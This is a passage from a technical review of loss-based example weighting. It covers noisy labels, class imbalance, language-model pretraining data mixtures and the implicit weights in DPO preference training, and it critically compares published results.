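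*Delving into Sample Loss Curve to Embrace Noisy and Imbalanced Data* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2022) compares several methods on CIFAR-10 under 18 combinations of label noise (0%, 20% or 40% wrong labels) and class imbalance (the largest class between 1 and 200 times the size of the smallest). Averaged over these combinations, test accuracy was 74.49% for plain cross-entropy, 71.59% for focal loss, which favours high-loss examples, and 60.63% for co-teaching. On CIFAR-100, the averages were 46.76% for cross-entropy, 43.85% for focal loss and 36.55% for co-teaching.

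The average shows the risk of always raising or always lowering the weights of high-loss examples without knowing which problem the data has. It covers very different conditions, so it doesn't show that co-teaching is worse than plain training whenever labels are noisy.

### Reducible loss

Instead of discarding all high losses, a method can estimate how much of each loss training could remove. Mindermann and colleagues, whose work on outliers came up earlier, ask which example would most reduce the loss on held-out data if the model trained on it. Trying every example would be too expensive, but Bayes' rule offers a shortcut. The amount by which an example improves the prediction of the held-out labels equals, up to a constant, the amount by which the held-out data improve the prediction of that example's label. The result is the reducible loss:

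$$\text{reducible loss} = \text{current model's loss} - \text{reference model's loss}$$

In principle, the reference model would be trained on both the held-out data and everything the main model has trained on so far, but Mindermann and colleagues train it once, on the held-out data alone. It can be much smaller than the main model. At each step, they draw a large random batch and train the main model on the tenth of it with the largest reducible loss.

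The next table works through four invented examples. Each probability is the one that the model gives to the recorded label.

| Example | Current probability | Reference probability | Current loss | Reference loss | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already learned | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.11 | −0.09 |
| Hard, correctly labelled | 0.04 | 0.60 | 3.22 | 0.51 | 2.71 |
| Wrong label | 0.01 | 0.015 | 4.61 | 4.20 | 0.41 |
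| Coin toss | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.11 |

Selecting by loss alone would choose the wrong label first. Reducible loss selects the hard example instead, because the reference model's low loss on it shows that its label can be predicted from other data. Neither model can predict an isolated labelling mistake or a coin toss, so subtracting the reference model's loss cancels most of the loss on those examples.

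Mindermann and colleagues trained models on CIFAR-10 with and without random labels on 10% of the images. Without added noise, training on the examples with the highest loss reached 90% accuracy, compared with 87% for uniform training and 91% for selecting by reducible loss. With the random labels, training on the highest-loss examples reached only 28%, while uniform training reached 85% and reducible loss stayed at 91%.

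The comparison gave reducible loss extra information, since its reference model trained on half of the original data and the other methods did not use that half. But the method also sped up training without held-out data, when Mindermann and colleagues split the training set in two, trained a small reference model on each half, and used each model to score the half it had not seen.

The method treats an example as unlearnable when the reference model predicts it poorly, even if a better model could learn it. If the reference model in the table gave the hard example a probability of 0.04 instead of 0.60, the example's reducible loss would be zero and the wrong label would rank above it. The reference model need not be accurate overall, but it has to predict the hard examples that matter better than the current model does.

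Rare groups are the most exposed to this problem. Mindermann and colleagues built a version of CIFAR-100 that kept all the images in 20 classes and only 6% of those in the other 80. Selection by loss drew more images from the small classes than uniform training did, and selection by reducible loss drew somewhat fewer. The reference models had seen few images from those classes and had a higher loss on them. Mindermann and colleagues warn that this could harm minority groups and suggest training the reference model on data that represent all groups fairly.

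Consistent labelling mistakes cause the opposite problem. If sellers regularly list one kind of jacket as a coat, a reference model trained on their listings learns the mistake and has a low loss on those listings. The reducible loss then stays large until the main model learns the mistake too. Later work applies the same subtraction to individual tokens in language-model training.

### Weights learned from a trusted set

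A small set of carefully checked labels provides information that the noisy data cannot. Ren and colleagues, who argued that reweighting is ill-defined without an unbiased set, choose each batch's weights so that the next update lowers the loss on such a trusted set. They first compute how that loss would change if each training example had slightly more weight. For a small step, this depends on whether the example's gradient $g_i$ points the same way as the average gradient on the trusted set, $g_{\text{trusted}}$:

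$$w_i \propto \max(0,\; g_i \cdot g_{\text{trusted}})$$

Suppose the model has two parameters and the trusted gradient is (2, 1). An easy example with a gradient of (0.2, 0.1) has a dot product of 0.5 with the trusted gradient, and a hard example with a gradient of (2, 0.5) has one of 4.5. After rescaling, their weights are 0.1 and 0.9. A wrongly labeled example with a gradient of (−4, −2) has a dot product of −10, so its weight is zero. A rule based on gradient length would give that example the most weight, but this rule excludes it because its gradient points in the opposite direction to the trusted one.

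Ren and colleagues proved that, with small enough steps on a smooth loss, the loss on the trusted set never rises. The guarantee covers only what that set contains. If the set has no lynxes, it provides no direct evidence that the photographs of lynxes are useful. If the annotators who checked it share a mistaken convention, the method will favour labels that follow it. The extra passes also make training take about three times as long.

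*Meta-Weight-Net* (Shu, Xie and colleagues, 2019) uses the trusted set to learn a general weighting rule instead of a separate weight for each example. A second network takes an example's loss as its only input and returns a weight between 0 and 1, which makes the weights more stable. The learned weights rose with the loss when the classes were unbalanced and fell with it when 40% of the labels were wrong, so the method recovered both of the older rules from data. But because the weight depends only on the loss, a hard example and a wrong label with equal losses get the same weight.

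This restriction matters most when noise and imbalance occur together. Jiang, Li and colleagues reran Meta-Weight-Net in their 18 CIFAR-10 settings, using 100 checked images per class. The version designed for noisy labels averaged 74.13% accuracy, slightly below the 74.49% of plain cross-entropy. With balanced classes and 20% wrong labels, it raised accuracy from 90.30% to 90.80%, but with 40% wrong labels it lowered it from 88.45% to 88.25%.

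### Loss over the course of training

Hard examples and wrongly labelled ones that have the same loss at one point in training may have had different losses earlier. Jiang, Li and colleagues found that in small classes, the losses of correctly and wrongly labelled images became very close as training went on. But while the learning rate was high, the loss on wrongly labelled images stayed stable, and the loss on correctly labelled ones rose sharply and then fell quickly.

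CurveNet first trains a classifier on all the data while repeatedly raising and lowering the learning rate, and records each example's loss in every epoch. It subtracts the average loss of the example's class from each recorded loss, so that examples in a small class do not look mislabeled merely because all the losses in that class are high. A second network then turns the loss curve and the class label into a weight, using a trusted set as Meta-Weight-Net does.

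CurveNet averaged 75.70% accuracy across the 18 CIFAR-10 settings, 1.2 points above plain cross-entropy, and 50.49% on CIFAR-100, 3.7 points above it. In one setting with 20% wrong labels and a 20-fold imbalance, plain training reached 77.89% and CurveNet reached 81.61% with its largest trusted set. When the trusted set was instead the ten images in each class with the lowest loss, accuracy was 79.02%. Most of the gain in that setting therefore came from checked labels rather than the loss curves alone.

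Hu and colleagues' entropy variant of Selective Backprop ignored the recorded label, and Li and colleagues show why that can be a problem even when entropy is tracked over a whole training run. They compared two photographs of moles, one labeled correctly and the other mislabeled "melanoma", and found nearly identical entropy curves. Their signed entropy integral uses the label by adding the prediction's entropy in each epoch if the predicted class matches the recorded label, and subtracting it otherwise.

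For example, suppose the network's prediction differs from a hard image's label for 50 epochs at an entropy of 1.0 and matches it for 100 epochs at 0.6. The image's score is −50 + 60 = 10. An image with a wrong label that differs from the prediction for all 150 epochs at 0.8 scores −120. A correct but unusual label that the network never learns to predict would also score far below zero, so the method relies on the network eventually learning the hard examples.

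Li and colleagues set the threshold at the average score of some random images that they move into an invented extra class. They measure performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged labels that are wrong and the share of wrong labels that the method flags. On skin photographs with 10% wrong labels, chosen to imitate a classifier's typical confusions, F1 was 47.75%, compared with 42.96% for the best competing method. If the two shares were equal, more than half of the flagged labels would have been correct. With 50% wrong labels, F1 was 79.91%, but that task is easier because flagging every image would score 67%.

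### Learned weights without a trusted set

Moturu, Muzammil and colleagues (2025), in *LiLAW*, avoid both the trusted set and the second network. Their rule uses the probability $p$ that the model gives to the recorded label and the highest probability $m$ that it gives to any class. If $p = m$, the model agrees with the label. With $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+\exp(-z))$, the weight is

$$w = \sigma(\alpha p - m) + \sigma(m - \beta p) + \exp\!\big(-\tfrac{1}{2}(\delta p - m)^2\big)$$

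The first term responds mainly to easy examples, the second to hard ones, and the third to those in between. After each training batch, the method adjusts $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\delta$ to lower the weighted loss on a validation batch, which can itself contain wrong labels.

On CIFAR-100 with 50% random wrong labels, LiLAW raised accuracy from 75.20% to 76.55%, but it made almost no difference without noise. It also improved accuracy on all ten medical image datasets at 50% noise. The median gain was about 2.4 points, although accuracy on one dataset rose by 20 points.

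The formula limits how far LiLAW can suppress a wrong label. When the model gives the recorded label almost no probability, the first two terms of the weight sum to one whatever the parameters are, and the third is at least 0.61, so the weight is at least 1.61. When the model confidently agrees with a label, the weight is between 1 and 2.5, because the method requires $\alpha \ge \delta \ge \beta \ge 1$. A label that the model confidently rejects therefore has at least 0.64 times the weight of one that it confidently accepts, and can have 1.6 times as much. This keeps both rare examples and wrong labels in training.

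Moturu and colleagues proved that the first two terms separate correct from wrong labels if examples of each class get their true label more often than annotators confuse that class with any other single class, in either direction. For wrong labels, the first term is smaller and the second is larger, so the proof does not show that their total weight is lower. The proof also assumes, as Mansour and colleagues did for boosting, that one can learn from the data how often each input gets each label. When Moturu and colleagues tested how well the terms find wrong labels, the second term also gave high scores to hard examples with correct labels.

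### Tests on naturally occurring errors

Random label flips are easier to detect than many real mistakes, because they follow no pattern. Clothing-1M is a more realistic test. It has about a million images from shopping sites in 14 classes, mostly labelled from the sellers' text. The table shows test accuracy in percent for ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, from three separate sets of experiments.

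| Method | Extra information | Plain training | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reducible loss (Mindermann and colleagues) | Reference model trained on a tenth of the noisy data | 70 | 72 |
| Meta-Weight-Net (Jiang, Li and colleagues) | Trusted set | 68.94 | 73.72 |
| CurveNet (Jiang, Li and colleagues) | Trusted set and loss curves | 68.94 | 74.41 |
| LiLAW (Moturu and colleagues) | Prediction confidence and a validation set | 69.21 | 71.44 |

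All four methods improved on plain training, while selecting the examples with the highest losses lowered accuracy from 70% to 65% in Mindermann and colleagues' experiments. The methods with a trusted set gained the most, but training differed across the three sets of experiments, so small gaps between their results are hard to interpret. LiLAW improved accuracy even though, as its developers point out, at least two or three of the classes violate the condition in their proof. These are overall accuracies, so a method could achieve them while doing worse on rare kinds of clothing.

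Li and colleagues directly measured how well their method detects natural label errors. For chest X-rays from the CheXpert dataset, they compared labels derived from written reports with the majority vote of five radiologists. Their method had an F1 score of 83.59%, and the best of ten competing methods had 80.34%. On CIFAR-100N, a version of CIFAR-100 with mistakes by human annotators, their method scored 81.41% and the next best scored 79.21%.

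Detection can therefore work on natural errors as well as on randomly flipped labels. But Li and colleagues removed every image with an uncertain label before the X-ray test, and they leave ambiguous cases and disagreements between annotators to future work. Hard examples are most difficult to tell from wrong labels in those cases.

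## Does weighting by loss help language models in pretraining and fine-tuning?

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict each token of a text from the tokens before it. The label is the next token itself, so there are no annotator errors, but some text is still not worth learning, such as the scrambled characters, random identifiers and patternless lists found on web pages. The loss on a token is high when it is part of a fact the model hasn't learned yet, but also when no model could predict it from the earlier text. The loss is low on boilerplate such as cookie notices, which the model has seen many times.

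Methods that weight whole documents use the average loss over their tokens, which barely changes when the model learns a single fact. Suppose a 1,000-token article has a loss of 8 on the four tokens of an unfamiliar name and 2 on the rest. Its average loss is 2.024. If the model learns the name and the loss on those four tokens falls to 0.5, the average falls only to 1.994. A page of scrambled characters might have a loss of 8 on every token and stay there during training. A document's loss therefore depends more on what kind of text it is than on how much the model can learn from it.

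Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Take the Bull by the Horns*, ranked documents from C4, a large collection of web pages, by their loss under the language model LLaMA-2-7B. The document with the highest loss, 1.13, was part of an academic paper's reference list. They considered a psychology passage ranked 5,000th, with a loss of 0.54, more informative. But that passage calls thoughts and feelings "mental procedures" and reads as if a program had replaced words with synonyms, so a moderate loss doesn't guarantee good text either.

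Training can assign weights to individual tokens, documents or domains, such as code or encyclopedia articles. Token weights can emphasize just the unfamiliar name in the article above, while document weights apply to the whole article. All documents in a domain share one domain weight, so a single page of scrambled characters has almost no effect on the weight it receives.

### Three ways to weight documents

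Sow, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Loss-Based Sample Reweighting for Improved Large Language Model Pretraining*, compared three rules for weighting the documents in a batch. Each rule first rescales the losses so that the lowest in the batch becomes −1 and the highest becomes 1. It then turns the rescaled loss $h$ into a score $s$:

- LinUpper uses $s = \min(h+1,\,1)$, which rises up to the middle of the loss range and is flat above it.
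- Quadratic uses $s = 1-h^2$, which is highest in the middle and falls towards both ends.
- Extremes uses $s = |h|$, which is highest at both ends.

Each document's weight is proportional to $\exp(s/r)$, so a larger $r$ makes the weights more uniform. Training starts with $r = 100$ because a document's loss carries little information about it while the model is still learning basic patterns, and $r$ is lowered later. The table shows the weights at $r = 1$ for an invented batch of five documents, along with the uncapped exponential weights from worst-case optimisation.

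| Rule | Loss 1 | Loss 2 | Loss 3 | Loss 4 | Loss 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| LinUpper | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Quadratic | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| Extremes | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| Exponential, $\tau = 1$ | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.64 |

LinUpper worked best overall. Sow and colleagues say their most successful strategies give less priority to redundant or uninformative data, while *DataFlex* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) summarises LinUpper as giving larger weights to documents with higher losses. Both descriptions are right about the lower half of the loss range. In the upper half, LinUpper keeps the weight at its maximum, so a garbled document with the highest loss in the batch still gets more than its uniform share. Only Quadratic reduces the weight of such documents.

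The cap also depends on the range of losses in the batch. Suppose 127 ordinary documents have losses between 2 and 3 and one garbled document has a loss of 11. The middle of the range is 6.5, so all the ordinary documents are well below the cap and only the garbled one reaches it. The cap limits the garbled document's weight, but at $r = 2$ that weight is still about 1.6 times that of a typical ordinary document.

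### Results for models of up to 7 billion parameters

Sow and colleagues first trained models with 124, 210 and 300 million parameters on SlimPajama, a collection of text from seven domains. The largest model's average loss on held-out text was 3.13 with uniform weights, 3.10 with LinUpper, 3.19 with Quadratic and 3.21 with Extremes. The next table shows its results by domain, starting with the domain that had the lowest loss.

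| Domain | Uniform | LinUpper | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub (code) | 1.66 | 1.72 | +0.06 |
| ArXiv (scientific papers) | 2.34 | 2.34 | 0.00 |
| StackExchange (questions and answers) | 2.49 | 2.50 | +0.01 |
| Wikipedia | 2.88 | 2.85 | −0.03 |
| Books | 4.02 | 3.96 | −0.06 |
| Common Crawl (web pages) | 4.22 | 4.15 | −0.07 |
| C4 (web pages) | 4.27 | 4.20 | −0.07 |

LinUpper helped on the domains with high losses but hurt on code, which had the lowest loss. Code also got worse at both smaller model sizes. A likely explanation is that code is more predictable than prose, so a rule that downweights low-loss documents gives code less weight in almost every batch. When a batch mixes domains, weighting documents by loss therefore partly weights the domains too.

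On four multiple-choice tests, the 300-million-parameter model averaged 39.4% with uniform weights and 40.9% with LinUpper. With exponential weights, it averaged 35.7% at the weakest penalty for departing from uniform, and between 39.7% and 40.3% at stronger ones. On a regression problem where a quarter of the data were outliers, training with exponential weights diverged at a learning rate that worked for both LinUpper and uniform weights. These two comparisons are the paper's best evidence for limiting the weight given to high-loss examples.

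Sow and colleagues then trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on about 100 billion tokens from the web dataset FineWeb and a 7-billion-parameter model on about 175 billion. LinUpper raised the smaller model's average score across 19 tests from 46.56% to 47.55% and the larger model's from 49.79% to 51.14%. They concluded that larger models benefit more.

Most of the gain at 7 billion parameters comes from one test, SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive or negative. LinUpper raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score on it from 49.89%, about what guessing would achieve, to 69.38%, but lowered the 1.4-billion-parameter model's score from 66.86% to 59.40%. Without SST-2, the average gain is 1.5 points for the smaller model and 0.3 points for the larger one, so the evidence that the benefit grows with size depends on a single unstable test.

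The weighting in these runs was also mild. The largest weight in a batch can be at most $\exp(1/r)$ times the smallest, which is 12 times at $r = 0.4$, the setting for the small models, but only 1.6 times at $r = 2$, the listed setting for the largest. In the 7-billion-parameter run, the largest measured weight was about 0.01, while uniform weighting would give 0.0078, so the run provides little evidence about stronger weighting at that scale. Among the small models, the stronger setting $r = 0.2$ could make the results worse, possibly because too many low-loss documents then contributed too little to training.

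### The convergence result

Sow and colleagues also proved that weighting by loss can speed up training. Let $M$ be the number of examples, $f_i(\theta_t)$ the loss on example $i$ after $t$ steps and $\theta^*$ the best parameters. If no weight exceeds $2/M$, then after $T$ steps of gradient descent the average loss, measured at the average of the parameters so far, exceeds its minimum by at most

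$$O\!\left(\frac{\lVert\theta_0-\theta^*\rVert^2}{T}\right) + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\delta_t, \qquad \delta_t = \sum_{i=1}^{M}\Big(\frac{1}{M}-w_i\Big)\big(f_i(\theta_t)-f_i(\theta^*)\big)$$

With uniform weights, every $\delta_t$ is zero and the usual bound remains. If the weights favour examples whose loss is still far above its minimum, $\delta_t$ is negative and the bound tightens. Choosing the weights to minimise $\delta_t$ alone would put $2/M$ on each example in the half with the largest gaps between loss and minimum, and nothing on the rest. Sow and colleagues say this performs poorly in practice. Adding a penalty for departing from uniform weights gives a capped exponential rule with the same shape as LinUpper.

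The proof assumes that the losses are convex and that one set of parameters minimises the loss on every example. Under the second assumption, fitting a garbled document never makes the model worse on a good one, which rules out the main danger of upweighting bad data.

The bound also depends on how far each loss is above its minimum, while LinUpper uses the loss itself. If no amount of training would help a model predict a scrambled page, the page's loss is high but close to its minimum. Its term in $\delta_t$ is then about zero, so giving it extra weight doesn't tighten the bound.

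### Dropping the highest losses

Chen and colleagues asked whether a trained model could improve by training a little longer on the same kind of data. Their MidRanking method ranks the documents in each batch by loss, skips the quarter with the highest losses and trains on the next quarter. They reasoned that moderately high losses mark text that the model has not fully learned, while the highest losses come mostly from advertisements, reference lists and other noise.

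The experiment used two small models, OPT-125M and OPT-350M, with 100 batches of eight documents each. The table shows average scores over six tests, in percent.

| Training documents | OPT-125M | OPT-350M |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 41.34 | 43.58 |
| All documents | 41.41 | 43.87 |
| Highest quarter by loss | 41.43 | 43.86 |
| Second-highest quarter (MidRanking) | 41.43 | 43.99 |
| Lowest quarter by loss | 41.32 | 43.72 |

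Chen and colleagues concluded that always selecting the highest losses can harm a model. Their results offer little support for this, since selecting the quarter of documents with the highest losses tied with MidRanking on one model and was 0.13 points behind it on the other. Selection left only two documents in each batch, so these small differences could easily be due to chance.

Their second method, IR-DRO, uses the exponential weights from worst-case optimisation. They report that it beat MidRanking on various benchmarks, although it gives the most weight to the documents that MidRanking throws away. The paper argues reasonably for distrusting the highest losses, but its results don't show that removing those documents is better than limiting their weight.

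### Comparing the loss with a reference model

The methods above cannot distinguish unfamiliar text from unpredictable text. Excess-loss methods are meant to separate the two by subtracting a reference model's loss, as with the reducible loss described earlier.

DoReMi, which Xie and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies this idea to domains. Liang and colleagues describe three steps. First, a small reference model trains on the original mixture of domains. Then, as a second small model trains, the procedure raises the weight of any domain where that model's loss far exceeds the reference model's. Finally, the full-sized model trains on the resulting mixture. A domain gets no extra weight just for being hard for both small models.

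Rho-1, from 2024, applied the subtraction to individual tokens and trained only on those with the largest excess loss. In the article about the unfamiliar name, this could favour the name's four tokens over the rest, but only if the reference model already predicted the name well.

Liang and colleagues tested DoReMi by training models with 1.5 billion parameters on SlimPajama. Compared with the original mixture, DoReMi lowered the overall loss from 4.217 to 4.134 with 6 billion training tokens and from 3.584 to 3.562 with 30 billion. With 6 billion tokens, it lowered the loss on web text but raised it on code from 2.64 to 3.42. With 30 billion, it lowered the loss on code and slightly raised it on the larger web domain. Including the two small models, DoReMi took 1.79 times as much computing time as ordinary training. Longer ordinary training might achieve much of the small gain at 30 billion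 tokens with less computing time, although Liang and colleagues did not test this.

### Upweighting the domains with low losses

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Data Schedule*, weight domains in the opposite direction. Their method, LARE, keeps the mixture of training data fixed and multiplies the loss on each domain by

$$w_i \propto \ell_i^{-1/2}$$

where $\ell_i$ is a running average of the domain's loss. A domain with four times the loss of another gets half the weight. The method rescales the weights so that they average one over all tokens.

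The exponent comes from an argument about noise. At the best parameters for a domain, the gradients of its examples cancel on average, but any single batch still pushes the parameters in a random direction. For a simple classifier whose labels are wrong with a small probability, Li, Zhang and colleagues proved that the typical size of this push grows with the square root of the lowest achievable loss, so multiplying by $\ell^{-1/2}$ makes the noise about equal across domains. LARE therefore treats a high loss as a sign of unpredictability, whereas LinUpper treats it as a sign that the model has more to learn. Li, Zhang and colleagues present the argument as motivation for the exponent, not as a law that holds for language models.

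Every run trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on the same 30 billion tokens, seven parts general knowledge to one part mathematics. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, and GSM8K of school mathematics problems.

| Training | MMLU (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge first, then mathematics | 29.45 | 36.62 |
| Mathematics first, then knowledge | 31.78 | 0.76 |
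| Mixed, equal weights | 31.40 | 27.67 |
| Mixed, mathematics weighted twice as much | 32.27 | 38.59 |
| Mixed, LARE | 32.24 | 39.80 |

On average, LARE gave mathematics 2.3 times the weight of general knowledge, so the loss on knowledge was about 5.3 times the loss on mathematics. If all tokens otherwise count equally, this raises mathematics from 12.5% of the total weight to about 25%. A longer run on 240 billion tokens, which also included code, raised scores on five tests by an average of 7.84 points over equal weights. The gain was 17.06 points on GSM8K but only 0.83 on MMLU. Most of these results come from single runs, but the gains in mathematics are much larger than those in the other pretraining studies.

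In the table above, mathematics is the low-loss domain, but it is also the rare domain and the subject of one of the two tests. A fixed double weight worked almost as well as LARE, so the results support giving more weight to mathematics, but not necessarily to low-loss domains in general. The same formula would also upweight a domain of cookie notices, because it doesn't measure whether predictable text is useful.

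### Upweighting easy examples to limit forgetting

The second row of the table above shows an extreme case of forgetting, in which the model lost almost all its mathematical ability while training on general knowledge. Fine-tuning on a new task can damage earlier abilities in the same way. Sanyal, Prairie and colleagues (2025), in *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting*, reduce this damage by giving more weight to the fine-tuning examples on which the original model already has a low loss. These examples require little change to the model, so its parameters stay closer to their original values.

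They fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B on math problems. Compared with standard fine-tuning, their weights lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 0.8% but preserved 5.4% more accuracy on the pretraining datasets. For a linear model, they showed that the weights stall learning in some directions, which also limits overfitting to the new task.

The rule should also reduce the influence of wrong answers to which the original model assigns low probability, although it was not designed to. It would do the same to correct answers that contain something new, and it would give a large weight to mistakes the original model already makes. It therefore suits fine-tuning that draws out existing abilities better than fine-tuning that teaches unfamiliar facts.

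### Comparisons under the same conditions

Each of these papers tests its own method with its own data and settings, but Liang and colleagues ran several methods in one software framework with the same data and hardware. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3.2-3B on 100,000 instruction-response pairs. The table gives the final accuracy on MMLU in percent.

| Method | What it uses | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
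|---|---|---|---|
| All data, equal weights | Nothing | 39.4 | 31.9 |
| Random selection | Nothing | 39.3 | 43.1 |
| Selection by loss | Current loss | 40.0 | 42.9 |
| Reweighting (Sow and colleagues) | Current loss | 42.9 | 45.3 |
| LESS | Gradients and a validation set | 45.2 | 45.0 |
| TSDS | Similarity to a validation set, computed once | 42.9 | 34.5 |

On Llama-3.2-3B, reweighting beat equal weights by 13.4 points, but random selection, which doesn't use the loss, beat them by 11.2. Most of the apparent gain must therefore come from something other than picking out hard examples. Reweighting beat random selection by 2.2 points on Llama-3.2-3B and 3.6 on Mistral-7B. Selecting examples by loss was no better than random selection on Llama-3.2-3B and only 0.7 points better on Mistral-7B.

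The gains also varied by test. On GSM8K, Mistral-7B scored 11.75% before fine-tuning, 11.68% after fine-tuning on all data and 9.17% with reweighting. Liang and colleagues ran each experiment once and caution against reading much into small differences. LESS and TSDS had an advantage on MMLU because their validation set came from MMLU.

TSDS is an offline method that chooses the data before training starts, while reweighting and LESS are online methods that adjust as the model learns. Neither approach was consistently better. TSDS matched reweighting on Mistral-7B but fell far behind on Llama-3.2-3B. On the larger Qwen3-14B, TSDS and reweighting were almost equal on MMLU, at 72.14% and 72.24%, but TSDS did better on a set of harder mathematics problems, at 64.4% against 59.6%.

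*Rethinking Data Curation in LLM Training* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that its online method, ADAPT, consistently beat offline selection with the same amount of computation. According to Liang and colleagues, ADAPT sets its weights by comparing each example with a validation set, so its results support adjusting weights during training but don't show whether using the loss to set them helps.

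### Why the results point in opposite directions

The papers don't test their rules against each other, so any explanation of the disagreement is partly inference. The clearest difference is their goal. Sanyal and colleagues want to keep what a model already knows, and low-loss examples help because training on them changes the model little. Sow and colleagues want a new model to learn general text quickly, and it has less to learn from low-loss documents.

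LinUpper and LARE are harder to reconcile, since both aim to make pretraining more effective. Their results are consistent if each rule mainly helps the domains it weights more heavily. LinUpper improved results on books and web pages but worsened them on code, while LARE produced its largest gains in mathematics and code. A developer who judges a model by its average loss on web text would then prefer LinUpper, and one who judges it by mathematics and programming tests would prefer LARE. Neither preference would show that it is better in general to give more weight to high-loss or low-loss examples.

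Losses are also easier to interpret when compared within one domain than across domains. Code has a lower loss than prose even when a model has much left to learn about programming. Among news articles of similar length and style, a higher loss is better evidence of unfamiliar content. It might therefore make sense to upweight high-loss documents within each domain while setting the domains' total weights separately. Sow and colleagues tested something similar by adding LinUpper to DoReMi, which raised the average on four tests from 41.0% to 41.5%, but they did not compare losses only within domains.

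Data quality should also matter. If filters have already removed most garbled text, high-loss documents are more likely to be worth learning, and LinUpper's flat cap does little harm. In unfiltered data, more high-loss documents will be noise, and Sow and colleagues suggest that Quadratic could be useful in that case. They didn't test this by training language models on data with known amounts of noise.

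Whether to raise or lower the weight of high-loss text could depend on the stage of training, even on the same data. As the model improves, unpredictable text should make up a growing share of the high losses, as wrong labels do. Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025) built *ToReMi* on this assumption. They sorted the training text into topics and, for the first 4,000 steps, raised the weight of topics with above-average loss to as much as five times normal. After that, they lowered the weight of such topics to as little as a tenth of normal.

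They tested the method on a model with 124 million parameters after shuffling the characters in every document about technology. The two-stage version had the best average score. But a version that kept upweighting high-loss topics throughout also beat standard training on some tests, by 5.0% on one and 6.5% on another, even though the shuffled topic should have had a high loss and gained weight. Handling the noise correctly therefore probably doesn't explain all of the improvement. The noise was also easy to handle because all the damaged text belonged to a single topic, which the method could downweight without downweighting any undamaged text.

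Studies also differ greatly in how much their weights vary. LinUpper's largest weight was at most about 1.6 times its smallest in the largest model, while ToReMi's limits allow a ratio of 50. The survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) warns that poorly calibrated weights can destabilise training or make a model focus on narrow signals. Keeping the weights closer together limits the harm from garbled text but also the possible gain, which may be one reason the improvements at 7 billion parameters are so small.

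## What happens when the labels come from human preferences or weaker models?

After pretraining, developers usually train a language model on judgements of which of two answers to a prompt is better. These labels are less certain than the labels in pretraining, which are the next tokens of a text. Two people can prefer different answers without either being mistaken, and an annotator may not be able to tell which answer to a difficult question is right.

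The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has two stages. Developers first train a reward model to score the preferred answer in each pair higher. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to skip the separate reward model. The method, DPO, also weights every pair by how wrong the model is about it.

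### The weight inside DPO

Let $r(x,y)$ be the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, let $\pi_0$ be the starting model, and let $\beta$ set the strength of the penalty. The policy that best trades reward against the penalty is

$$\pi(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)} + \beta\ln Z(x)$. The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from another's. The language model therefore defines an implicit reward, $\hat r(y) = \beta\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$, which is positive for answers that training has made more likely.

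The preference margin $m$ is the implicit reward of the chosen answer $y_w$ minus that of the rejected answer $y_l$. DPO minimises $-\ln\sigma(m)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+\exp(-z))$. Differentiating gives the gradient for one pair:

$$-\beta\;\sigma\big(\hat r(y_l)-\hat r(y_w)\big)\;\big[\nabla\ln\pi(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\ln\pi(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

A step against this gradient raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. The weight on the step is $\sigma(-m)$, which is 0.12 at a margin of +2, 0.50 at 0 and 0.88 at −2. A pair at −2, where the model's ranking disagrees with the label, therefore gets about seven times the weight of a pair at +2, where it agrees. The weight never exceeds 1, whereas AdaBoost's weights can grow without limit.

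Wrong labels can still dominate, because the weights of pairs the model has learned shrink towards zero. Suppose 95 of 100 pairs have a margin of +4 and the other five, with wrong labels, have a margin of −4. Those five then get 74% of the total weight.

If a dataset records every rater's vote on a pair, the weights balance as they do in boosting, with half the total on the minority's votes. But most preference datasets record only one rater's choice or the majority's, so each pair has a single recorded vote and nothing in its data stops the margin from growing.

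Rafailov and colleagues found that removing the weight could make the language model degenerate. One likely reason is that the weight shrinks the updates from pairs the model has already learned. Without it, training keeps lowering the probability of the rejected answers in those pairs at full strength.

Every margin is zero when training starts, so the first update weights all pairs equally. How uneven the weights become after that depends on $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.01$, a common setting, a margin of 2 requires the ratio of the two answers' probabilities to change by a factor of $\exp(200)$. Pairs with margins of +0.4 and −0.4 get weights of 0.40 and 0.60, so the second counts only 1.5 times as much as the first.

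### A positive margin can hide a wrong ranking

DPO's margin measures how far the model has moved from its starting point, so it doesn't show which answer the model is now more likely to produce. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) proved that if the starting model gives the rejected answer $\exp(c)$ times the probability of the chosen one, the ranking flips only when the margin reaches $\beta c$.

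With $\beta = 0.1$ and $c = 20$, the margin has to reach 2 before the model prefers the chosen answer, and by then the pair's weight has fallen to 0.12. With $c = 50$, the margin has to reach 5, where the weight is 0.007. Probability ratios this large are possible because the probability of a long answer is a product over hundreds of tokens. DPO can therefore almost stop training on a pair while the model still prefers the rejected answer.

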